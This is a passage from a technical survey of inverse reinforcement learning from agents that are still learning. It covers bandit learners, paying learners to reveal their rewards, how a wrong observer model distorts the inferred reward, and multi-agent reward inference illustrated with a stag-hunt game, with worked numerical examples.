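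The bound is pessimistic. If the learner already knows the rewards, the standard error of the estimated gap between a₁ and a₃ at τ = 1 is about 0.035 after 10,000 rounds. The learner's early ignorance can matter more. If it spends the first 100 of 1,000 rounds believing that the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the gap estimated from the pooled frequencies averages 1.89 instead of 2. This bias shrinks as the learner makes more choices with correct beliefs.

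The guarantee also holds only once the learner has tried every action, since the logarithm of a zero frequency is infinite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this can take a long time when there are many actions. With several states, they apply the same estimator in each state and give less weight to errors in states that the learner rarely visits. This estimates the action values up to an unknown constant for each state, so the reward remains ambiguous up to potential shaping.

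| Error measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | At most 1 + f(T) with one state | Conjecture |
| Policy (KL) | No guarantee possible | Conjecture |
| Reward | No guarantee possible | Bound with the factor 1/κ_t |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that, with one state, some method keeps the total policy error for a Boltzmann learner on the order of √(kT)/τ. With several states, they expect the error to be on the order of √T/τ times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. They also argue that a bound of f(T) on the policy error would imply a bound of the same order on the best-response error. Their proof supports only a bound of √(T f(T)), which still grows more slowly than T if f(T) does.

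The reward bound already implies weaker guarantees than the conjectured ones. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the action with the highest estimated reward is at most 2e worse than the best action, and the KL divergence is at most 2e/τ. But both guarantees contain the reward bound's factor of 1/κ_t, which is absent from the conjectured bounds.

### When the observer knows the exploration rule

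An observer who knows how a no-regret learner explores can infer much more from it if the amount of exploration depends on the rewards. Guo and colleagues studied two standard algorithms for choosing among k actions with random rewards between 0 and 1.

Successive elimination tries all the remaining actions in turn. After n tries of each, the algorithm assigns their average rewards an uncertainty of

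C = √(2 ln T / n).

The learner drops an action when the action's average reward is at least 2C below the leader's, so it drops a much worse action early and keeps a close competitor for a long time. An observer can count how many times an action was tried before it disappeared, calculate C at that point, and estimate the action's gap from the best action as 2C. With T = 100,000, an action that disappears after 368 tries is about 0.5 worse than the best, and one that disappears after 1,474 tries is about 0.25 worse.

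The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm takes the action with the highest sum of average reward and uncertainty, so it always returns to a neglected action once that action's uncertainty is large enough. The observer looks for the last time the learner tries an inferior action before going back to the one it usually takes. At that point the two sums are almost equal, so the difference in average reward is close to the difference in uncertainty, which the observer can calculate from how often each action has been taken.

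For both algorithms, Guo and colleagues proved that the expected error in an action's reward is at most on the order of √(ln(n√k)/n), where n is now the expected number of times the learner tries that action. They also proved that no estimator can achieve an error below the order of 1/√n, whatever algorithm the learner uses. Averaging the observed rewards would also give an error of about 1/√n, so the observer loses little by seeing only the actions.

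This accuracy depends on knowing the details of the algorithm. If the observer does not know the constant in C, all the gaps share one unknown scale factor, but the observer can still conclude that one action's gap is twice another's. If the observer knows only that the learner explores efficiently, an estimate based on the counts alone does not converge to the true gap. An efficient learner tries an action with gap Δ about ln T/Δ² times, up to a constant of proportionality that can differ between actions.

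Guo and colleagues tested the UCB estimator on a search for the charging protocol that gives the longest battery life. They modelled the battery lifetimes from real experiments and physical simulations. The observer saw only which protocols the search tried, and its estimates of the lifetimes improved as the search went on, even with 20 protocols. This is a favourable case because people who run such experiments usually know which search algorithm they used.

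### Mistaking a learner for an expert

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* measures what happens when the observer has the wrong model of the learner. In its simulations, a person repeatedly asks for one of four options, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1 with an unknown probability. A robot sees the request and decides which option the person gets, but only the person sees the reward.

In a first test, the robot only watched five choices and updated a uniform prior over the four payoff probabilities. One simulated person was a greedy learner who took the option with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. When the robot modelled this person correctly, the log probability density at the true payoffs rose from 0 under the prior to 0.49. When it assumed an expert who knew the payoffs and occasionally slipped, the log density fell to −0.23, lower than if the robot had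 ignored the choices. Assuming an expert also gave a worse result than ignoring the choices for two of the other four learners.

Ignoring learning also does harm when the robot acts on its conclusions. A robot that always provides the option the person has requested most often works well for an expert who occasionally makes mistakes. But a greedy learner who starts with the wrong option keeps getting it and may never find out that another is better. In the simulations, the most effective robots first provided various options so that the person could learn, then watched the person's choices, and only then acted on what they had inferred.

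A person who learns well is not necessarily easy for a robot to learn from. Under the "win-stay-lose-shift" rule, the person asks for the same option again after a payoff of 1 and switches after a payoff of 0. Without help, a person following this rule performs poorly because they keep abandoning good options after a single failure. But the robot can infer the last payoff exactly from each request. With the robot's help, the average regret over 50 rounds was 3.5, close to the best unaided learner's 3.2.

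The robot's help could lower the total payoff if it assumed the wrong learning rule, though. When the robot modelled the greedy learner correctly, its help added 2.13 to the payoff. When it wrongly assumed the learner used win-stay-lose-shift, its help reduced the payoff by 0.60, and when it wrongly assumed an expert, its help reduced the payoff by 3.95. Some wrong models did no harm, since a robot trained to help the greedy learner also helped the other three imperfect learners. All these people were simulated, so the results do not show which model suits real people.

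### Paying the learner

An observer who can change the learner's rewards does not need to know its learning rule. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who can add a payment to each action and watch how a no-regret learner responds. The principal looks for payments that make the learner indifferent between its actions, because these reveal how much it values each action without them.

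For the three-action example, the rewards must first be halved to 1, 0.5 and 0, since the method assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Payments of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 then make every action worth 1.5. The principal does not know these payments and starts by paying 1 for each action. After every round, it lowers the payment for the actions the learner favoured and adjusts the rest so that the payments still add up to 3. The learner at first prefers a₁, so the payment for a₁ falls and the others rise. If the learner overreacts, the payments move back. The principal finally estimates the rewards, up to a constant, by averaging each action's payment over all rounds and reversing the sign.

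The proof treats this as a contest in which the learner tries to raise its income and the principal tries to lower it. If the average payments were far from the ones that make the learner indifferent, some action would have been worth more than 1.5 on average, because the payments have a fixed total. A no-regret learner would have earned nearly that much. But the principal's adjustments also have low regret, which keeps the learner's average income close to 1.5. The average payments must therefore be close to those values.

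Simply raising the payment for a₂ until the learner switches to it does not work, Zhang and colleagues explain, because the learner's choices also depend on earlier payments. A learner that has so far done better than any fixed action can choose badly for a long time and still have low regret, so the moment when it switches may give no information about its rewards.

If the learner's regret over T rounds is at most C√T, the principal can find the rewards of k actions to within ε in on the order of (k³ + C²k²)/ε² rounds. Any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, because a learner with low regret can still ignore small enough differences in reward. The smallest possible total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so precise estimates are expensive.

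Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, reduced the dependence on the number of actions from k³ to k. Their method narrows down the reward differences by halving and tells the learner when a new context begins. They assume the learner keeps what it learns in each context separate, so earlier payments do not affect its behaviour in a new one. A program can satisfy this by running a separate copy for each context, but a person may remember the earlier payments.

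Interacting with the learner is not always enough to infer its payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) studied a player who cannot pay the learner and can influence it only through moves in a repeated game. They constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For every strategy the player might use, some no-regret learner conceals which game it is in well enough that the player loses a fixed amount per round in one of them. The player can recover the learner's payoffs if it knows enough about the update rule, for example that the learner uses a particular gradient method with known step sizes.

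### Preferences and irrationality

All these guarantees assume that the learner eventually performs well according to its own reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what behaviour reveals without this assumption. It describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is the agent's reward and the planner p maps a reward to a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

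Behaviour alone then places no restriction on the reward. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, if only by ignoring the reward. An agent that always takes a₁ in the three-action example could be

- maximising the rewards (2, 1, 0),
- minimising the rewards (−2, −1, 0), or
- taking a₁ out of habit, with no preference at all.

Experiments in other environments can resolve much of the ambiguity about an optimal agent's reward. They do not help when the learning rule is unknown, because each of these explanations can be extended to fit whatever the agent does next. Without further assumptions, someone who acts on an inferred reward cannot rule out a loss half as large as the worst possible one.

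Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that this does not help:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Running its planner on its reward gives the policy, so a program for the pair is almost a program for the policy.
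2. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For example, the reward can be 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that maximises immediate reward. This pair is therefore nearly as simple as the simplest one.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite also takes only a few instructions. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a reward from its negative.

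They also argue that a realistic description of a person is much more complex than the degenerate pairs. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price someone offers for chocolate, and why it affects the price of wine less. This part of the argument is informal, and they present it as a conjecture.

The problem remains even if we watch the agent learn. The state in their setting can include the agent's whole history, so a complete course of learning also counts as a policy. An agent that gradually settles on a₁ could be getting better at maximising one reward or worse at maximising its negative. Jacq and colleagues exclude the second reading by assuming that the learner's return rises, which is reasonable but is not inferred from the behaviour.

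One reply is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language designed for the purpose the true pair could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but an observer who chose a language because it favoured the true pair would be building the answer into that choice.

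A more important reply is that people judge one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. In their view, an observer needs such assumptions as well as data, though a few simple ones may be enough.

The argument is also weaker for an artificial learner whose training code is available. The observer can read from the code whether the learner raises or lowers its expected reward, and does not have to infer the planner from behaviour. People have no such code, and some researchers have tried to learn the planner from data instead. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties.

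### How far a wrong model distorts the reward

Any assumption the observer makes about people will be at least slightly wrong. Much research tries to make these assumptions more realistic, but *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Skalse and Abate have since answered this for three common models, assuming the observer has unlimited data from one environment. In their analysis, the Boltzmann model uses the action values of an optimal agent, while the entropy-regularised model includes future entropy bonuses in its action values.

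| Observer's model | Errors that still give the right optimal policy | Errors that still rank all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any, if every action has some probability and the optimal actions have the highest | Wrong temperature |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | Wrong temperature |
| Optimal | None | None |

If the observer only wants to find the best policy, it can therefore use the Boltzmann model whatever pattern the learner's mistakes follow, as long as the learner's most frequent choice in every state is optimal. A learner early in training often doesn't meet this condition. If it believes that the rewards in the three-action example are 1, 1.5 and 0, it chooses a₂ most often, and the observer wrongly concludes that a₂ is best.

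If the observer wants to rank all policies, a wrong temperature is still the only harmless error, and the temperature may even differ from one reward function to another. If the learner's mistakes do not follow the Boltzmann formula at any temperature, the observer can get the ranking wrong even with unlimited data.

No model in the table tolerates wrong transition probabilities, and none tolerates a wrong discount factor unless the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes. With either error, even the inferred optimal policy may be wrong. These theorems concern what the observer can guarantee, and the error in a particular case may be small. In the two-state example, where γ = 0.5, suppose the observer knows that moving gives no reward but believes that γ = 0.9. The calculation then gives rewards of 0.15 instead of 0 for staying in A and 0.85 instead of 1 for staying in B, so the best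 policy is still to go to B and stay there.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) separately analyses the size of these errors and concludes that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. It also cites a 2021 empirical study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors but more accurate models reduced them, so improving the model can still be worthwhile.

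Rachel Freedman and colleagues studied observers who are mistaken about which options the agent is choosing from, a mistake that can be catastrophic. It is easy to make when the agent is still learning. For example, if a film viewer has never come across thrillers, an observer who assumes the viewer considered and rejected them will wrongly infer that the viewer dislikes them.

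## Inferring the rewards of several agents that learn together

When several agents train in the same environment, each can learn while observing the others, and its best behaviour depends on what they do. Caliskan and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars from different companies that meet during a lane change. One company may have prioritised speed and the other safety. Neither car can access the other's reward function, but each can watch the other drive.

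The standard model is a Markov game, a decision process in which all the agents act at the same time. Agent i receives a reward rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) that depends on the state s, its own action aᵢ and the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ. The next state also depends on everyone's actions. In a simple example with one state, two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. The table gives agent 1's reward first, and its values come from *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025).

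| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hunts stag | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 hunts hare | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Equilibrium in place of optimality

In this game, each agent's best choice depends on what the other hunts. Most multi-agent IRL therefore assumes that the observed agents have reached an equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing only its own policy. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose independently. The hunting game has three Nash equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag a quarter of the time. A correlated equilibrium also allows a shared signal, such as a coin toss that decides whether both hunt stag or both hunt hare. In a logistic equilibrium, each agent follows a Boltzmann policy for its action values, given the others' policies, so agents make mistakes but rarely ones that lose a lot of reward.

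MA-AIRL, which Yu, Song and Ermon introduced in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), uses a variant of the logistic equilibrium. The agents take turns redrawing their actions from Boltzmann policies that respond to the others' latest actions, and the equilibrium is the long-run distribution of joint actions. For each agent, MA-AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of a policy learning to imitate it. The classifier contains a reward estimate and a separate shaping term. The recovered rewards had an average correlation with the true ones of 0.88 in a simulated task where three agents had to reach three landmarks, and 0.69 in a competitive task. But Yu and colleagues recorded the agents only after training them, and they assume that the experts' policies form a unique equilibrium.

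*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) assumes only that each player in a repeated game has low regret, and infers the set of private values consistent with that assumption. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) refines the idea and tests it on experiments in which the researchers had set the players' values. Its estimates were significantly more precise than those of methods that assume Nash equilibrium, in both two-action games and advertising auctions.

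### Many games with the same equilibrium

Suppose an observer sees both agents hunt stag every time and assumes they are playing a Nash equilibrium. In the feasible reward set that Freihaut and Ramponi describe, agent 1's reward for stag must be at least as high as its reward for hare when agent 2 hunts stag, and the same must hold for agent 2 when agent 1 hunts stag. Agent 1's rewards when agent 2 hunts hare can be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two games that fit the observation as well as the true one.

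| Outcome | True game | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only agent 1 hunts stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Only agent 2 hunts stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first alternative, hunting stag is better whatever the other agent does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. In the second, hunting hare together gives both agents very low rewards, and the game has new equilibria in which one agent hunts stag and the other hunts hare. An observer who picked the wrong game could therefore badly mispredict what the agents would do from another starting point.

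The ambiguity grows with the number of agents. If five agents have five actions each, there are 3,125 joint actions in every state. A Nash equilibrium without randomisation restricts each agent's reward for only five of them, those in which the other four agents keep to their equilibrium actions. Seeing all the game's equilibria would narrow the set of possible rewards, but Freihaut and Ramponi point out that computing even one is intractable in general.

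### Entropy regularisation and the averaged reward

Entropy-regularised games have a unique equilibrium only if the temperature τ is high enough, although Freihaut and Ramponi turn to these games because, they argue, the equilibrium is unique. When both agents have the same temperature, the hunting game has one logistic equilibrium if τ is above about 0.28. At τ = 0.25 it has three, in which each agent hunts stag with probability 0.03, 0.13 or almost 1. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) analyses this critical temperature for coordination games with two agents and two actions.

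The temperature matters especially for learners, which often explore less as they improve. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) studies a stag hunt in which hunting hare is the safer choice. Agents that began by hunting stag switched permanently to hare if one of them explored enough for a while, even though exploration later fell back to zero. Their reward functions and final temperature were the same as before the switch, so neither can explain the change in behaviour.

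Having several equilibria makes it harder to predict behaviour from rewards, but it does not prevent an observer from working backwards. In each logistic equilibrium, every agent has a Boltzmann policy, so the formula for an entropy-regularised expert still applies if the other agents count as part of the environment. For two agents it becomes

Σ_b π₂(b|s) r₁(s, a, b) = τ ln π₁(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')],

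where b is agent 2's action. The left side is agent 1's reward for action a, averaged over what agent 2 does. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that this average is all that single-agent theory can recover.

In the hunting game, let x be the amount by which agent 1 prefers stag to hare when agent 2 hunts stag, and y the same amount when agent 2 hunts hare. The true values are x = 3 and y = −1. If the agents have temperatures of 2 and 1, they hunt stag with probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.89. Agent 1's policy then gives the observer one equation:

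0.89x + 0.11y = 2 ln(0.78/0.22) ≈ 2.53.

The values x = y = 2.53 also satisfy it, although they make stag the better choice whatever agent 2 does. If the observer knows that the game is symmetric, agent 2's policy gives a second equation, 0.78x + 0.22y ≈ 2.09, and solving the two together gives values close to the true ones. This works only because the agents' temperatures differ, since with equal temperatures they would have the same policy and the two equations would be identical.

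Further restrictions on the reward can also help identify it. Freihaut and Ramponi consider zero-sum games in which each reward is the sum of a term for the agent's own action and a term for the other's, and find that the reward is identifiable up to a constant. The hunting game does not have this form, which would require x and y to be equal. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) studies zero-sum games with known features and proves that the reward is unique exactly when the equilibrium policies satisfy a rank condition.

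The rewards are also difficult to estimate. To find the reward for a pair of actions, the observer has to divide by the probability of the other agent's action, so errors are largest where that action is rare. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of agents. It also grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest action probability, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16.

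### One update by one agent

Multi-Agent Learning from Learners (MA-LfL), a method by Caliskan and colleagues, assumes that every agent learns by soft policy improvement, not that the agents are in equilibrium. In each round, the agents keep their policies fixed for several episodes and then all update them at once.

While the policies are fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Its transition probabilities and rewards are averages over the other agents' policies π₋ᵢ:

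P̃(s'|s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) P(s'|s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

r̃ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over the others' joint actions. The single-agent inversion theorem therefore applies. If agent i changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′, then

r̃ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + shaping = τ ln πᵢ′(aᵢ|s) + τγE[KL(πᵢ‖πᵢ′)(s')],

where the expectation covers the others' actions as well as the next state, so the observer also needs to know the others' policies.

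Soft policy improvement never makes a single learner worse off, but it can when several agents learn together, because each agent responds to policies that the others are about to change. Suppose τ = 0.25 in the hunting game, and agent 1 hunts stag 90% of the time while agent 2 does so only 5% of the time. After one update, agent 1 hunts stag 4% of the time and agent 2 almost always does, and each agent's expected reward has fallen from 0.23 to 0.12. The theorem still holds because it depends on how the agents update their policies, not on whether the update helps them.

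### Why several updates reveal more

One update reveals only the reward averaged over the others' current policies. The next update gives a different average because the others' policies have changed. The table shows this for the hunting game when both agents start by choosing at random and τ = 1. The game has only one state, and future rewards do not matter (γ = 0).

| Update | Agent 2's chance of stag before the update | Agent 1's average advantage from stag | Agent 1's chance of stag after the update |
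|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Second | 0.73 | 1.92 | 0.87 |
| Third | 0.87 | 2.49 | 0.92 |

The observer can calculate the average advantage by multiplying τ by the log ratio of the two action probabilities in agent 1's new policy. The first update gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 1. Both the true values and x = y = 1 satisfy this equation. The second update gives 0.73x + 0.27y = 1.92. Only x = 3 and y = −1 satisfy both equations, so the observer can determine from the agents' learning values that it could not determine from a single equilibrium.

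Suppose an observer wrongly assumed that the agents had already reached a logistic equilibrium after the first update. It would then combine agent 1's new policy with agent 2's new policy instead of agent 2's old one, which gives the equation 0.73x + 0.27y = 1. Even if the observer knew that y = −1, it would infer that x is about 1.7.

In a game with one state, this approach needs at least as many sufficiently different policies of the other agents as those agents have joint actions, which is 625 for four other agents with five actions each. The equations also become nearly identical as the policies settle. In games with several states, shaping also remains undetermined unless the reward has a restricted form, such as depending only on the state and the agent's own action. With such a reward, if the other agents affect the transitions, each change in their policies acts like a new environment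 with the same reward, and a rank test for several environments could show whether the reward is identifiable.

An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, use the same kind of evidence, the actions of agents that are still learning, to infer the unknown rule that sets those agents' payoffs, such as a congestion toll. They argue that equilibrium behaviour is not enough to identify the rule, since different rules can have the same equilibria. For a candidate rule, their method calculates what each agent would have received for every action it could have taken, given what the others did. It models each agent as moving its score for each action a fraction η of the way towards that action's payoff, then choosing by a Boltzmann policy over the scores. The method adjusts the rule to make the recorded actions as likely as possible under this model.

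An and Du proved that such data can identify the differences between an agent's payoffs for its own actions. An observer cannot use the data to learn how much the agent gains from what others do. In the hunting game, adding 5 to agent 1's payoff whenever agent 2 hunts stag would change none of agent 1's choices, so an observer could not tell whether agent 1 receives this bonus.

MA-LfL fits each agent's reward to all the observed updates, as the single-agent method does. However, the paper's loss function compares the estimated reward for each recorded joint action with a target that depends only on agent i's own action, so it does not make full use of the changing averages. After a single update, the best fit would be the same whatever the others did. To separate x from y reliably, the loss would have to average the estimated reward over the others' actions before comparing it with the target.

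### Predicting the next update

In the basic version of MA-LfL, the agents infer one another's rewards from a complete record of training. In a semi-online version, each agent revises its estimates after every round using only the newest batch of trajectories. The agent can then predict how the others will change their policies next and check the prediction one round later.

As with a single learner, predicting every log probability accurately guarantees an accurate reward estimate, but with several learners the guarantee covers only the averaged reward. For rewards that depend only on the state, Caliskan and colleagues also give a bound that uses the KL divergence between the predicted and actual policies. This bound is easier to check, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards relative to τ.

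They also bound the prediction error in terms of the reward error, but this guarantee is much weaker. If the averaged reward is wrong by at most δ, the errors can add up over future steps, so the action values can be wrong by up to δ/(1 − γ) and the log probabilities by up to twice that amount divided by τ. With τ = 0.3 and γ = 0.96, a reward error of 0.06 allows errors of about 10 in the log probabilities.

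A successful prediction also tests only the current average. In the hunting game, an observer who believed that x = y = 1 would predict the first update perfectly. The observer would then predict that agent 1's chance of hunting stag stays at 0.73, and would discover the mistake when that chance rises to 0.87.

The agents in MA-LfL infer one another's rewards but do not use these inferences to choose their own policies. If they did, they would no longer follow the update rule that the theorem assumes. Suppose agent 1 foresees agent 2's first update and responds to a 73% chance of stag instead of 50%. After one update, agent 1 will hunt stag 87% of the time. An observer who expected an ordinary soft improvement would infer an average advantage of 1.92 instead of 1.

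Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, model agents that act on their beliefs about one another. Each agent starts with a list of reward profiles that its teammate might have and updates their probabilities as it watches the teammate act. The observer reconstructs these beliefs and applies maximum-entropy IRL to each agent separately, using the agent's beliefs to simulate its teammate. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, the method recovered the rewards well when the list included profiles close to the true ones. When Wu and colleagues added profiles with the opposite goals, the inference failed to converge. The agents learn about their teammates but already know how to pursue their own goals.

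### The test of MA-LfL

Caliskan and colleagues tested MA-LfL with two agents on a grid of nine squares. Both agents start in the top left corner, try to reach the bottom right corner, and can move in four directions or stay put. The observer knows the transition function. In the first setting, both agents are rewarded for being near the goal and far from each other. In the second, one agent is rewarded for being near the other, which is rewarded for keeping its distance. After ten rounds of learning, the recovered rewards had the following Pearson correlations with the true ones.

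| | Both agents avoid each other | One agent seeks the other |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.04 |
| Agent 2 | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 0.42 ± 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 0.44 ± 0.01 |

These correlations are moderate at best, although the paper describes them as high. To see whether the method could tell the two kinds of reward apart, Caliskan and colleagues also compared each estimate with the wrong reward. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.47 with the right reward and 0.40 and 0.32 with the wrong one. The method therefore detects something about whether an agent seeks or avoids company, but the average difference in correlation is only 0.15.

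Much of the correlation could come from the distance to the goal, which both rewards include. If all 81 combinations of positions count equally, the negative distance to the goal alone has a correlation of 0.74 with either true reward. An estimate that ignored the other agent could therefore have scored higher than MA-LfL did.

The method may have worked despite the low correlations, because it recovers rewards only up to shaping, and shaping can change the correlation. In the two-state example, the reward an observer recovers from exact policies after the first improvement correlates at only 0.67 with the true reward, although it leads to the same optimal policy. Testing whether the recovered rewards predict the agents' later policies would have been more informative.

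The averaging problem also doesn't arise in this test, because both rewards depend on the agents' positions, not their actions. Averaging over the other agent's next action therefore leaves the rewards unchanged. It is unclear how well MA-LfL works when the reward depends on the combination of actions, as in the hunting game. Caliskan and colleagues did not test it with more than two agents or with other learning algorithms, though they expect it to work with PPO.

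### Shared features with separate weights

In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) infer rewards from a fixed set of recordings, without a simulator or a model of the environment. They write each agent's reward as rᵢ(s') = wᵢ·Φ(s'), where s' is the state the agents reach. A neural network learns the features Φ, which all the agents share, while each agent has its own reward weights wᵢ. The weights therefore show how differently the agents value the same features.

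For each action an agent can take, MA-UITD estimates the discounted future total of each feature, averaged over what the other agents are likely to do. The action's value is the weighted sum of these totals. MA-UITD trains the weights and totals so that the recorded actions have higher values than the alternatives, and trains the totals and features to be consistent from one step to the next.

MA-UITD assumes that the agents have finished learning and that a fixed joint policy produced the recordings. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues used experts they had already trained. If the recordings came from agents still in training, the method would blend their early and late behaviour into one policy.

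With discrete actions, the method's inferred rewards correlated better with the true ones than those of MA-AIRL and another baseline in all three simulated games. With continuous actions, the average Pearson correlation was 0.83 in a cooperative game, but only 0.34 for the adversary in a competitive one. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the inferred rewards as compatible with the behaviour, and do not claim to identify the true ones.

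MA-UITD was also applied to five pairs of mice that received a reward only if both went to the same zone. In each pair, one mouse tended to lead and the other to follow. The leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own location, whereas the follower's rose strongly when the two mice were close together. This fits the idea that followers value closeness, but the evidence is limited, since a follower might stay close only because it has learned that this leads to food. The model adds up separate terms for each mouse's position and for the distance between them, so it cannot exactly represent a reward for being in the right zone together, and the distance term may have captured part of that reward.

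## How reward estimates change as training proceeds

An observer who watches a learner for long enough will revise the estimated reward many times, and the revisions can have three causes. The observer may have collected more data about unchanged behaviour. The learner may be getting better at pursuing the same reward. Or the reward itself may have changed, as when a thirsty animal has had enough to drink. These causes can look alike in a plot of the estimated weights.

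### More data about the same behaviour

Suppose the observer watches a Boltzmann expert in the three-action example, with true weights (2, 1) and τ = 1. The expert's policy never changes. Estimates based only on the action counts scatter around the true weights, and the scatter shrinks as the observer sees more choices.

A prior adds a drift to this scatter. If a Bayesian observer starts with independent normal priors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for both weights, the estimate is typically about (1.7, 0.7) after 100 choices and (1.96, 0.96) after 1,000. The estimate rises because the data increasingly outweigh the prior, but someone who saw only these two estimates might think that the agent had come to care more about everything, and about a₂ in particular.

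This cause is the easiest to rule out. The observer can use the same number of choices at every stage of training and compare any remaining change in the reward estimate with its standard error.

### Growing skill under a fixed reward

The gradient learner in the three-action example starts by choosing at random and has η = 0.3. If an observer knows each of its policies exactly but treats each one as the policy of a Boltzmann expert with τ = 1, the log ratios of the action probabilities give the following weights.

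| Steps taken | Chance of a₁ | Estimated w₁ | Estimated w₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.81 | 0.57 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 2.88 | 0.66 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 5.02 | 0.70 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 7.47 | 0.70 | 10.7 |

The estimate of w₁ passes the true value of 2 at the twelfth step and keeps growing. Action a₁ always gives more reward than the learner's average, so every step raises the parameter for a₁, and without an entropy bonus nothing stops it from rising.

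The estimate of w₂ levels off instead. Once the learner's average reward r̄ is above 1, a₂ and a₃ both give less than the average reward, so their parameters fall. Each step lowers the parameter of a₂ by ηπ(a₂)(r̄ − 1) and that of a₃ by ηπ(a₃)r̄. As r̄ approaches 2, the two parameters fall equally fast when a₂ is twice as likely as a₃, so the gap between them settles near ln 2, or 0.69. This limit depends on the ratio of the two actions' shortfalls from the best reward (1 and 2), so doubling all the rewards would not change it.

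The ratio of the estimated weights therefore drifts from 2.0 to 10.7 although the reward is constant. Rescaling the weights to a common length would remove their growth but not this change of direction. An observer who fitted the gradient model would recover (2, 1) from any of these steps. The estimates would also end at the correct weights if the learner received an entropy bonus with τ = 1, because its policy would then approach the Boltzmann policy that the observer assumes.

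### Telling growing skill from a changed reward

One test compares a single reward for all stages of training, as in the loss of Jacq and colleagues, with a separate reward for each stage. The observer sets aside some of the choices from each stage and fits both models to the rest. Separate rewards always fit the data used for estimation at least as well, because they include the single reward as a special case. They should predict the held-out choices better only if they capture real differences between the stages.

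Reward weights fitted separately to each stage may still reflect learning rather than a change in the reward. Suppose the observer uses a single reward with the correct ratio of 2 to 1 and allows for growing skill by fitting a different temperature at each stage. After ten steps, the best temperature is almost exactly 1, which predicts action probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The learner's actual probabilities are 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11. The best separate weights for this stage would typically make 1,000 held-out choices nearly 2,000 times more likely than the shared reward does. An observer who knew those weights would conclude that the reward had changed, when only the model of learning was wrong. A shared reward combined with the gradient model would fit every stage exactly.

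Predicting the next policy update is a more direct test. Suppose the reward for a₂ jumps from 1 to 3 after the tenth step, making a₂ the best action. The Boltzmann estimate moves from (1.81, 0.57) to (1.88, 0.70). Without the jump, it would have moved to (1.95, 0.59). Both new estimates still put a₁ well above a₂, and with the changed reward the Boltzmann estimate takes 13 steps to rank a₂ first. An observer who fits the gradient model to the parameter change recovers the new weights, (2, 3), after one step.

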